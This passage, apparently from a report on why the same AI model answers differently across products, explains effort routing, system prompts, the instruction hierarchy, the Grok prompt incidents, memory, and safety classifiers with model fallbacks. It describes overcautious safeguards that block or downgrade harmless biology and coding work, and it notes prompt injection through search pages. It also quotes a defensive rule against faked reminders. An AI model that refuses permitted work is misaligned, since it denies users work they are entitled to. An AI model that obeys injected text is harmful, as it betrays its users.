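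Extra computation also brings diminishing returns. In the test of procedures that use different amounts of computation, the baseline solved 56.3 percent of the problems with an average of 18,200 tokens. The simple rule solved 65.0 percent with 28,900, a gain of 8.7 points for 10,700 extra tokens. Using gpt-oss-120b as the router added another 8.8 points but took 42,400 more tokens. Larger routers solved 80 to 83 percent but used 156,000 to 280,000 tokens. These procedures differ in more than how long one model reasons, but the results show why a vendor would not want to use the most token-intensive one for every message.

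A published score should include the effort setting beside the model's name, as Artificial Analysis does when it lists "gpt-oss-120b (High)". The number of tokens and the time taken matter too, since models with similar accuracy and cost can differ greatly in speed. For example, Li and colleagues estimated that Qwen3-Thinking took 262.1 seconds on one set of tasks and GLM-4.6 took 32.4.

The name of a thinking level doesn't fully specify how long a model thinks. OpenAI tunes each model separately and states that thinking times are not directly comparable between models, so "High" may mean something different after an upgrade. OpenAI can also change what a level means on an existing model. On 10 January 2026 it reduced the thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking at the Standard and Light levels because it had found that users preferred faster answers. It also accidentally reduced the Extended level,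 so subscribers who had chosen more thinking got less than before until OpenAI restored it on 4 February.

Providers can also change the defaults. When OpenAI added a choice of thinking times in September 2025, it made Standard the default and turned the previous default for Plus users into an option called Extended. Plus users who kept the new default got less reasoning than before. Anthropic has also changed the default effort in Claude Code, its programming tool.

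### Automatic choice and the single product name

The best argument for automatic choice is that most people never change a default. Before the GPT-5 router, fewer than 1% of free users used a reasoning model. The router raised that share at least sevenfold without requiring anyone to learn the models' names or judge a question's difficulty. Benchmarks that compare routers with the best single model don't measure this benefit, because free users who don't touch the menu get the cheap model for everything. Even a mediocre router could give them better answers on hard questions.

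When one product name covers several models, poor answers are hard to interpret. Someone who asked "GPT-5" a hard question and got a bad answer could not easily tell whether OpenAI's best model had failed or the router had chosen a weaker one. In mid-2026, ChatGPT did not always show that reasoning had taken place when Instant passed a question to Thinking and the reasoning was brief. Test results can be hard to interpret for the same reason. *RouterArena* ranked GPT-5 as a router and found it more accurate than its rivals but much more expensive. If the test used OpenAI's API, which lacked ChatGPT's router, that result describes the model and not the system ChatGPT users had.

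The vendor's incentives also affect which model answers. In the two-model example, the vendor wastes money if it sends an easy question to the stronger model, but the user gets a wrong answer if the weaker model receives a question it can't handle. The vendor decides how to balance these errors, and users can't inspect that choice. The conflict is sharper under a subscription than under per-token pricing, because the vendor earns the same fee whichever model answers.

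Using one model with adjustable effort removes part of the problem. The weights are the same at Instant and High, so knowledge and tone should vary less, and the menu shows the chosen level. This approach does little for people who never change the setting. For them, an automatic system that can raise the effort on a hard question is probably better than a fixed low setting, provided it shows when it has done so and lets them ask for more.

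## How do system prompts and added context shape behaviour?

Two people can ask the same model the same question at the same effort and get different answers, because the model also receives text that neither of them wrote. Much of that text is the system prompt. A product can also add memories, personal settings, search results and reminders, and it can remove parts of a long conversation.

### How instructions become text

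The model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one text, with the system prompt at the start and only the chat template's markers to tell them apart. The system prompt can affect the logits at every step of the answer.

A written rule is therefore weaker than one enforced by the engine. In the example about the sky, suppose the system prompt forbids the word "clear" and this lowers its score from 2 to −1. At temperature 1, its probability falls from 67 to 9 percent, so it still appears about once in eleven draws. A large enough negative logit bias would ban the token completely.

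Some chat templates don't mark the system prompt. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Language Models Choose Sides* that the template for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, joins system instructions to the user's message.

### Why system instructions outrank the user's

Models learn in training to favour the system prompt. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models were easy to hijack because they often gave a developer's instructions and a stranger's text the same priority. The researchers generated examples in which instructions of different rank conflicted, and used them to train models to ignore the lower-ranked ones. The models became much harder to hijack, even with kinds of attack that the training had not covered, and lost little of their general ability.

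OpenAI now publishes its ranking of instructions, the "chain of command", in the Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a few hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, hold whatever a developer or user says. Most other rules are defaults that instructions can override. For instance, if a user asks for a comic insult, the model should generally provide it despite a default against abuse. Tone can also adapt to the context without a request, but truthfulness and objectivity should give way only to explicit instructions.

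OpenAI has promised not to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. But developers who build their own products can give the model a point of view.

The Model Spec is partly a target, because OpenAI usually writes it for behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models and acknowledges that training can't cover every situation. To measure how closely models follow the document, OpenAI released a test with 596 short conversations covering 225 specific points in it. With fewer than three conversations per point on average, a model could pass the test and still break a particular rule fairly often.

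### How often the system prompt wins

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight open models on 41 pairs of incompatible rules, such as writing in JSON or in plain prose. When the models received only one rule, they followed it more than 94 percent of the time. When the system prompt contained one rule and the user's message the other, the share of answers that followed the system prompt ranged from 10 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 96 percent for the highest-scoring model.

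To isolate the effect of position, the researchers also put both rules in the user's message. Gemma 4 31B followed a rule 45 percentage points more often when it was in the system prompt, while Llama 3.1 8B followed it 29 points less often. The difference was only 2 points for Gemma 3 27B, whose template joins the system prompt and the user's message. The priority of a system prompt therefore depends on training and the template, and in some models it is minimal.

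The system prompt's wording also affects behaviour, but how much depends on the model. A more authoritative system prompt raised compliance by 27 points in gpt-oss-20b but barely raised it in Llama 3.1 8B.

Llama 3.1 8B is a small, old model, and newer ones seem to do much better on average. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations five times each in *IH-Benchmark*. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6 percent of cases on average. Some of the requests were indirect, such as asking for "a couple of examples" when the system prompt had banned the word "example". When the conflicting instruction was in a tool's output, such as an email the model had opened, the models followed the user's wishes in only 69.6 percent of cases. Overall scores ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 percent. Stricter wording helped some models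 but not others.

The researchers designed the test around conflicts, so these rates don't describe ordinary chats. They also work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products. But a developer who needs a rule to hold every time should still enforce it with software outside the model.

An operator can also change which of several conflicting instructions a model follows by adjusting its internal activity, without editing the prompt or retraining the model. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that Llama's internal activity just before it began to answer predicted with 97 percent accuracy which instruction it would follow. When they adjusted that activity while the model was writing, the share of coherent answers that followed the system prompt rose from 13 to 53 percent on four kinds of conflict. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) pursues a similar idea, on the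 grounds that a model can internally give too much weight to the user's request.

### A published Claude prompt

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) is a page in Indonesian that contains the 9 November 2026 version of the system prompt in English. Anthropic writes much of the prompt as a description of Claude, in sentences such as "Claude uses a warm tone".

The prompt provides facts that the weights lack or may have wrong. It includes the current date and the end date of Claude's reliable knowledge, May 2026. It describes how Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and restored it in July, events that came after Claude's training data. It also includes a warning that one American eating disorder helpline no longer exists, along with the name of a replacement.

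A newer model can make a correction in the system prompt unnecessary. An older Claude model would deny that Donald Trump was president, so Anthropic added a correction to its prompt. Willison noticed that the correction was gone from the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, whose knowledge extends to January 2026.

The tone and formatting instructions are very specific. Claude should keep its answers brief, ask at most one question per reply, and avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". It should use lists when the user asks for them or when the material is complicated enough to need them.

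The prompt first tells Claude to refuse only when helping would create a specific risk of serious harm, then sets stricter rules for certain subjects. For example, Claude may not write or explain malicious code in the app, even for educational purposes.

The prompt also identifies the selected model as Claude Opus 5 and includes a note that the user may have chosen Claude Fable 5.2 and been redirected by a safeguard. Without this note, the model might treat a confused user as simply mistaken.

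The Opus 5 prompt contains little about tools. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German page that also gives the prompt in English, contains more. After its last tool call, Claude must state the answer in one or two sentences, and "Done." does not count as a reply.

Anthropic can also revise an older model's system prompt long after training has finished. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) lists a new prompt dated 9 November 2026, when Claude Opus 5.5 was already available.

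### What an API user gets without it

A developer who calls Claude Opus 5 through the API gets the same weights without this prompt. Unless the developer supplies the date, the model can only estimate it. It also lacks the information about the suspension of Fable 5, and it may recommend the helpline that has closed. Its tone and the length of its answers depend on its training and whatever the developer writes, so answers may be longer or contain the words that Anthropic bans in the app. The app's rule against malicious code is also missing, although the model's training and Anthropic's other safeguards still apply.

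Copying the published prompt into an API request doesn't reproduce the app. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentioned. The model described detailed rules for using the tool and said they came from one of several blocks that the app adds for features such as memory, web search and file creation. A model's account of its own prompt can be wrong, but this one fits Anthropic's statement that some versions are unpublished.

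### An unauthorized change to Grok in May 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a version of its chatbot Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 the bot began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

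VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reports xAI's explanation that somebody made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. According to a fragment quoted in *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, the instruction applied "even if the query is unrelated", which would explain why a question about baseball triggered it.

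xAI restored the earlier prompt and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also promised closer monitoring and new controls on who could change them. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that the company had blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February as well.

### Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

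*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's public prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Days later, the bot posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler.

xAI gave a different cause. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, it said that an update late on 7 July had changed code upstream of the bot, meaning software that runs before the model does. The update unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. According to Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler*, this made the bot susceptible to the content of existing posts on X, including extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then removed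 the old code and published a new prompt.

Both sets of instructions could have contributed. The public line encouraged more provocative claims, and the old instructions made the bot more likely to pick up the views in the posts it was answering. The timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed. xAI also said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", which is reasonable if it means nobody had changed the weights. But the weights still determined how the model responded to those instructions, and Czopek reports that Grok's training probably played a part.

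The July incident also shows that a published prompt file may not contain everything the model receives if other code can insert instructions when the service assembles a request.

### A user's identity in the system prompt

In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models treat information about a user differently when it is in the system prompt. They used six commercial models and 50 descriptions of people, covering characteristics such as religion, politics and health. In one experiment, each model wrote 200 words about every group for every kind of user, and another program scored how negative each text was.

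The researchers defined bias as the gap between the most and least negative descriptions of the same group, averaged over all groups. If scores for centrists ranged from 0.1 when the user was a liberal to 0.7 when the user was a socialist, the gap for centrists would be 0.6. The table shows how much higher the average gap was when the user's identity was in the system prompt instead of the user's message.

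| Model | Difference in bias |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.003 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.062 |
| GPT-4o | 0.127 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists served to preserve economic inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described centrists as people who draw on both left and right when the user gave the same information in a message.

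A second experiment asked models to rank four cases for help in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants. For five of the six models, an identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those produced without any identity. In one transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D when the user's message said the user was Black, and A, C, B, D when the system prompt did. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which in the absence of ties is

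τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Four cases make six pairs. Only B and C changed places, so τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. A value of 1 means identical rankings.

Neumann and colleagues attribute these differences to position, but the two prompts also differed in content. The user message contained only "I am" followed by the identity. The system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction could easily account for much of the effect, especially the socialist's hostile view of centrists. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' experiment is a cleaner test of position because it used the same rules in both places. Neumann and colleagues' results are better evidence that one hidden sentence about the user can change what a model says about other people and whom it puts first.

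### Drift in long conversations

A system prompt often loses influence as a conversation gets longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier research that found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds, and other work in which models eventually returned to their default behaviour.

One proposed reason system prompts lose influence in long conversations is that the model's attention is spread over more text. A 2,000-token system prompt makes up 95 percent of the text when the user has written 100 tokens, but only 5 percent once the conversation reaches 40,000. If attention were spread evenly, the prompt's share of it would fall by the same amount. Attention is uneven, so the drop may be smaller.

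Fading attention doesn't seem to fully explain why instructions lose their effect over a conversation. *DIAL* (2026) presents a method that steers the model at every token, so the model doesn't have to keep attending to an instruction at the start. The effect still weakened, and between the second and tenth turns, answers scored 0.65 points lower than answers to the same requests asked alone. The method was trained only on single replies. A version trained on long contexts scored between 1.33 and 1.49 over ten turns, while the original had fallen to 0.75 by the tenth. Training on short exchanges may therefore be another reason why instructions fade.

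Drift does not necessarily keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that it levelled off in both artificial and more realistic tasks, and that reminders of the goal lowered the level. For example, if each turn removed half of the existing drift and added one unit, the total would rise from 1 to 1.5 and then 1.75, but never exceed 2.

In a long chat, a user is more likely to notice a gradual change, such as answers getting longer or a requested persona fading, than a sudden one. The available evidence doesn't show that instructions stop working at a particular turn. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) mentions a claim from blogs that compliance collapses between turns 5 and 20, but describes the claim's source as an illustrative example.

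### Memory, presets, tools and search results

A product with memory stores notes about the user and adds them, or the relevant ones, to the text of later chats. The weights don't change, so deleting a note removes its influence from future chats. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude users can view, edit and delete remembered items. Memory is on by default for Free, Pro and Max users and off for Team and Enterprise organizations. It leaves out sensitive topics such as health and beliefs unless the user chooses to include them.

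Custom instructions are standing requests that the user writes once, such as "use metric units". Personality and style presets offer similar control, but the user picks from a menu and the vendor writes the wording. A user who chose a playful style months ago may have forgotten it and wrongly attribute the jokes to a new model.

Tool descriptions specify what each tool does and what information it needs. They affect whether the model looks something up or answers from memory. Anthropic doesn't publish these descriptions with its prompts, although Willison considers the descriptions arguably more important than the prompts for getting the most out of the app.

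Search results can supply newer facts than the weights contain, but they also add text written by third parties. The same question can get different answers if the search engine returns different pages. A page may also contain instructions aimed at the model, and the models McCauley and colleagues tested resisted these less reliably than they resisted direct requests from users.

### Reminders and missing history

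Some products add instructions in the middle of a conversation. The Opus 5 prompt lists six kinds of reminder that Anthropic may send when a classifier flags something or another condition is met. They include reminders about images, cybersecurity, ethics and intellectual property, and one that helps Claude keep to its original instructions in long conversations. Anthropic adds the long-conversation reminder to the end of the user's message, so the model may become more formal or cautious without any visible cause.

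A user could fake the reminders that Anthropic adds to user messages. Anthropic therefore tells Claude that real reminders will never loosen its restrictions, and that it should be cautious about any text in a user's message that looks like a reminder.

When a conversation gets too long for the context window, the product has to drop something. It can cut the oldest turns or replace them with a model-written summary. If a user mentioned a nut allergy in the first message and the product later cut it, the model could recommend a walnut cake. A summary might keep the allergy but lose the exact wording of a contract. The user can often still see the original message, which makes the model look careless.

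A summary can also carry over a mistake. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to stop helping with a weapon even if a summary of an earlier session shows it already helped. Without that instruction, the model might treat the earlier help as permission to continue. Losing history can also hurt programming tools, as it did when Claude Code discarded the model's earlier reasoning.

### Two users with the same question

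Suppose Ana and Ben both ask Claude Opus 5, "What should I cook tonight?" They use the same app and the same effort setting, but the model reads different text for each of them:

| Part of the text | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Published version | Unpublished version for chats with web search |
| Memory | Vegetarian, cooks for two children | Turned off |
| Preferences | "Give me one suggestion" | None |
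| Search results | None | Three pages about winter stews |
| Earlier messages | None | A discussion of cheap cuts of beef |
| Question | What should I cook tonight? | What should I cook tonight? |

Ana will probably get one vegetarian recipe that children like, and Ben will probably get several ideas for beef stew. Both answers could be good, and we can't infer anything about the weights from the difference between them.

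Suppose Ana told Claude last month that she has diabetes. By default, memory leaves out health topics, so the model may suggest something unsuitable. Adding "I have diabetes" to her question would probably change the answer more than switching to a stronger model.

### Does a prompt change only the style?

Much of Anthropic's published prompt concerns the model's manner, and training limits how much a prompt can change. The drift back to default behaviour in long conversations suggests that training leaves strong habits. A prompt also can't make a model reliably follow instructions that its training has taught it to neglect, as the results for Llama 3.1 8B show.

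But prompts can also change the substance of an answer. A model given the current date can correctly say how long ago something happened. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic forbids Claude to reproduce song lyrics or draw known characters, so Claude should refuse requests for either. The prompt includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison tried the same request, Claude refused to draw Sonic and offered a skateboarding axolotl. He tried it only once, but the animal almost certainly came from the prompt.

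Anthropic also uses prompts to correct serious weaknesses. Its safety report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 acknowledges that some responses about suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models, and that some areas of child safety needed improvement. It says that updates to the system prompt in Anthropic's chat app largely fixed these problems. Although Anthropic was assessing its own fix, its account is evidence that prompts affect more than style. The updates don't apply to the API, so a developer who builds a counselling app on the same weights has to write and test equivalent instructions.

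## What happens when a safety classifier flags a conversation?

When a safety classifier flags a conversation, the service can block the answer, replace it with a stock message, show a warning or send the request to a different model. The vendor decides which of these happens and can change that choice without changing the model's weights, because the classifier is separate from the model.

### Refusals and blocks

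When a model refuses a request, it writes the refusal itself, based on its training and prompt. It may explain its reasons, offer part of what the user wanted, or help if the user asks again. When a classifier blocks a request, a separate system stops the model from answering or cuts its answer off, even though the model might otherwise have helped.

Developers can't always tell whether a refusal came from a classifier or from the model itself. In Anthropic's API, both kinds can end with the stop reason "refusal" (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). A second field then names the classifier responsible, for example "cyber" or "bio". If that field is empty, developers still can't tell which kind it was, because some refusals fit no named category (Anthropic, *Refusals and fallback*).

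### Where the checks take place

An input classifier examines the prompt. It can stop a request before the vendor incurs the cost of generating an answer, but it has to predict what the answer would contain. An output classifier has more information because it examines what the model has written, but it delays the response if it runs only after the answer is complete.

A streaming classifier checks the text while the model is still producing it, which avoids the delay of waiting to check the finished answer. The user may see part of an answer before it stops. Claude's API has worked this way since the Claude 4 models, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*.

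Some classifiers read a model's internal activity instead of its text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage check for cybersecurity. First, a small program called a probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes on anything that seems related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines those conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block.

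Users can recognize a block most easily because they get an error or a notice. A replacement can be more confusing if the stock message reads like the model's own words. A warning lets the conversation continue and may be addressed to the model, as with the reminders Anthropic adds to some flagged messages. In a handover, the user gets a full answer from a different model, which may be weaker or have a different tone.

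### Thresholds and safety margins

A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the service acts if the score is above a threshold. Suppose a biology classifier scores a question about how vaccines work at 0.2 and one about how a virus's outer shell assembles at 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 lets both through, 0.5 stops only the second, and 0.1 stops both.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of missing a harmful request and F the cost of flagging a harmless one. Flagging is worthwhile if pH is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

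p > F / (F + H)

If missing a harmful request is 999 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the vendor should flag every request with more than a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful. About 999 in 1,000 of the requests just above that threshold are harmless.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this policy a "safety margin". The company deliberately sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably benign, and it made the margin for Claude Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. Handing requests to another model makes a wide margin easier to justify. If an answer from a weaker model is a tenth as bad for the user as no answer, F falls to a tenth of its value, and the threshold falls by almost exactly the same factor.

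### Why most flags are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful use is rare. Suppose a service has a million sessions, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier flags 95 percent of the harmful sessions and 1 percent of the harmless ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
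| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier correctly classifies 99 percent of sessions, yet about 99 percent of its flags are false. Lowering the threshold would raise the share of false flags further. If the classifier caught 99 of the harmful sessions but flagged 5 percent of the harmless ones, the vendor would stop four more harmful sessions but get about 40,000 more false alarms.

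A second check removes most of the false alarms. Suppose a fast first stage flags 98 percent of harmful sessions and 5 percent of harmless ones. A slower second stage confirms 97 percent of the harmful sessions it receives and 2 percent of the harmless ones. Together they still catch 95 of the 100 harmful sessions, but false alarms fall from 9,999 to about 1,000, and the slower model examines only 5 percent of all sessions. About 91 percent of the final flags are still false.

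Long sessions also give the classifier more chances to make a mistake. If each harmless request had a 0.1 percent chance of being flagged, a session of 50 requests would have about a 5 percent chance of at least one flag.

### What screening costs

Anthropic has published figures for two generations of its constitutional classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of rules about permitted and prohibited content. A language model uses these rules to generate the classifier's training examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues reported that their system raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

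*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a two-stage design, like the one in Fable 5.1, that reduced both refusals and computation. It refused 0.05 percent of real traffic and needed a fortieth of the computation of a version that fully checked every exchange. At that rate, about 500 of every million harmless requests would be wrongly refused, down from 3,800 at the earlier rate of 0.38 percent.

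These rates are low partly because Anthropic had been using its classifiers against a narrow range of requests, mainly about biological and other weapons. A classifier that covers most of biology or hacking will flag far more, however well it works.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (attempts to extract a model's abilities to train a competitor). Claude Mythos 5 had the same weights but fewer safeguards, and only vetted organizations could use it. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the app told the user.

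Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback, and that Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos in the rest. That figure includes both justified and unjustified fallbacks, and it is an average over very different users. Anthropic had chosen to redirect most of biology and chemistry, so a biologist could expect a fallback on most work questions, while a novelist might never see one.

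The safeguards drew immediate complaints. Silicon Canals objected that a model marketed for scientific research could not explain what a prion is without switching to a weaker one. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

The effect on cybersecurity was just as strong. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive tasks in a mode that blocked flagged requests without passing them to a fallback model, and it made no progress on any of the tasks. The tests included no attempts to evade the safeguards, so they measure how much an ordinary user would be denied, but are little guide to what a determined attacker could do. When fallback is on, Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests. Anthropic therefore found the later Fable 5.1's cybersecurity performance "nearly identical" to Opus 4.8's, although the same weights,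 sold as Mythos 5.1, were Anthropic's strongest to date in that field.

### Five points on a benchmark

The safeguards can also lower scores on tasks unrelated to their purpose. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in areas like physics simulation, formal proofs and making code run faster on graphics chips. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 55.8 percent. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of its cyber safeguards had intervened.

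A gap of 5.1 points equals about three of the 66 tasks. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so if the two runs were independent, the gap would be slightly less than two standard errors of the difference, and chance could account for some of it. Still, the gap is in the expected direction, since the flagged tasks went to Opus 4.8, the weaker model. paddo points out that none of the listed subjects is cybersecurity, which would make these interventions false positives.

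Scores also depend on how a test counts these interventions. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5.1 got a zero for any task on which the safeguards intervened, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. On most other tests, the fallback model completed the task and its result counted towards Fable's score. A published score for Fable therefore measures the model, classifier and fallback together, and Mythos's score is a better guide to the weights.

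A handover can make a service more willing to help with questionable requests. In the system card, which paddo quotes, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone. The fallback models had answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

### How the classifiers changed over the summer

The rate of flags on Fable 5 rose and fell within three months, although the model's weights stayed the same. Fable 5 returned from its suspension on 1 July with a new classifier that closed a gap reported by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic warned that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A programmer who compared Fable 5 in June and July could easily have concluded that Anthropic had weakened the model.

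In August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Anthropic first rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, with advice from internal and external experts. It then produced new training examples from those rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests.

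After the update, users could ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms with far fewer interruptions. Research in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback. These fields are dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. Anthropic's example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

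The 85 percent figure is the drop in how often the classifier intervened. It doesn't measure what share of the remaining flags are mistaken or how many harmful requests the new version misses.

Fable 5.1 followed in September. By Anthropic's count, its cyber safeguards produced 60 percent fewer false positives, and it allowed users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. But Anthropic does not use "false positive" consistently. In its biology post, the term includes very low-risk requests that fall within the safety margin. In the Fable 5.1 system card, it means uses the classifier was never intended to block, and the company says separately that it will keep blocking some benign uses out of caution. A programmer may therefore still run into unnecessary fallbacks that a count of false positives leaves out.

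### The rules for Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are again one underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). The fallback depends on the subject and on the model the user has chosen. The table combines Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The second also covers Opus 5.5.

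| Flagged subject | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Some work on developing leading AI models | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's hidden reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

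Safeguards can still apply where there is no fallback. Opus 5's protections for biology are similar to those of Opus 4.8. The restriction on AI development covers a few specialized tasks, such as designing chips for machine learning. Fable 5 originally limited some of this work without telling users.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including memories, files, search results and data from connected services. If a user asks Fable 5.2 to summarize a folder of 40 papers and one is about toxicology, that paper could trigger a fallback even though the user typed nothing about poisons. Anthropic is also starting to consider an account's "trust signals" on Opus 5 and 5.5, so the same message might be flagged for one customer and not for another.

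After a fallback, the app shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The menu then stays on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If someone asks a virology question while planning a holiday, for example, Opus will also write the remaining travel advice. Switching back may not last, because the virology question is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again.

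Users can turn automatic switching off. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model.

### A different default on the API

Developers who use Fable through the API get an automatic fallback only if they ask for one. A flagged request returns a success code with the stop reason "refusal", and if the flag came before any output, the answer is empty. An application that checks only for error codes could show its user a blank reply.

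A developer can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or name up to three. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains what happens next:

- If the classifier stops a streamed answer partway through, the fallback model continues from the text already written. One reply can therefore begin with Fable and end with Opus.
- If the developer isn't streaming, the API discards the partial answer and the fallback model starts again.
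- Later requests in the same conversation go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, though Anthropic doesn't guarantee this.
- If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer gets the refusal after all.

The second model may also have less information about the task than the first did, because models older than Fable 5.1 can't read Fable 5.1's stored reasoning and the API removes it. In a program with several agents, Bricken and colleagues note, only the agent that was refused switches models, and the others stay on Fable. A single piece of work can then contain output from two models.

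Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, including those flagged for biology. Its stated reasons are that these categories have few false positives and that charging discourages organized attacks. As the base-rate example shows, most of the people charged could still have done nothing wrong, even with a low false-positive rate.

### Cybersecurity checks at OpenAI

OpenAI introduced a similar handover in early 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous abilities. Automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*.

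OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic but acknowledged the monitors might also flag legitimate work, some of it unrelated to security. Many of the checks applied to accounts rather than individual requests, so a flagged developer could have received GPT-5.2 even for ordinary programming until OpenAI restored access, which usually required proof of identity. OpenAI planned to move most checks to individual requests.

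When the switching began, request logs showed which model had responded, but only a test version of the Codex command-line program displayed a message about the switch. Someone using another version would have noticed only that the work had got worse.

OpenAI's current API safeguards rely more on withdrawing access. They apply to models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity. These should include GPT-6 Astra, the first to be rated Critical according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can suspend access to the model, apparently for seven days, and requests return a "cyber_policy" error. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers to send a separate identifier for each of their users. If they don't, OpenAI may suspend the whole organization for one user's activity.

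This system makes blocking obvious, since an error is hard to mistake for a poor answer. But a false positive does more harm, because a wrongly suspended OpenAI customer gets nothing from that model, whereas a wrongly flagged Fable user still gets an answer from Opus. OpenAI applies different safeguards in Codex and has sometimes, as with GPT‑5.6 Sol, let users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

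### Emotional conversations in ChatGPT

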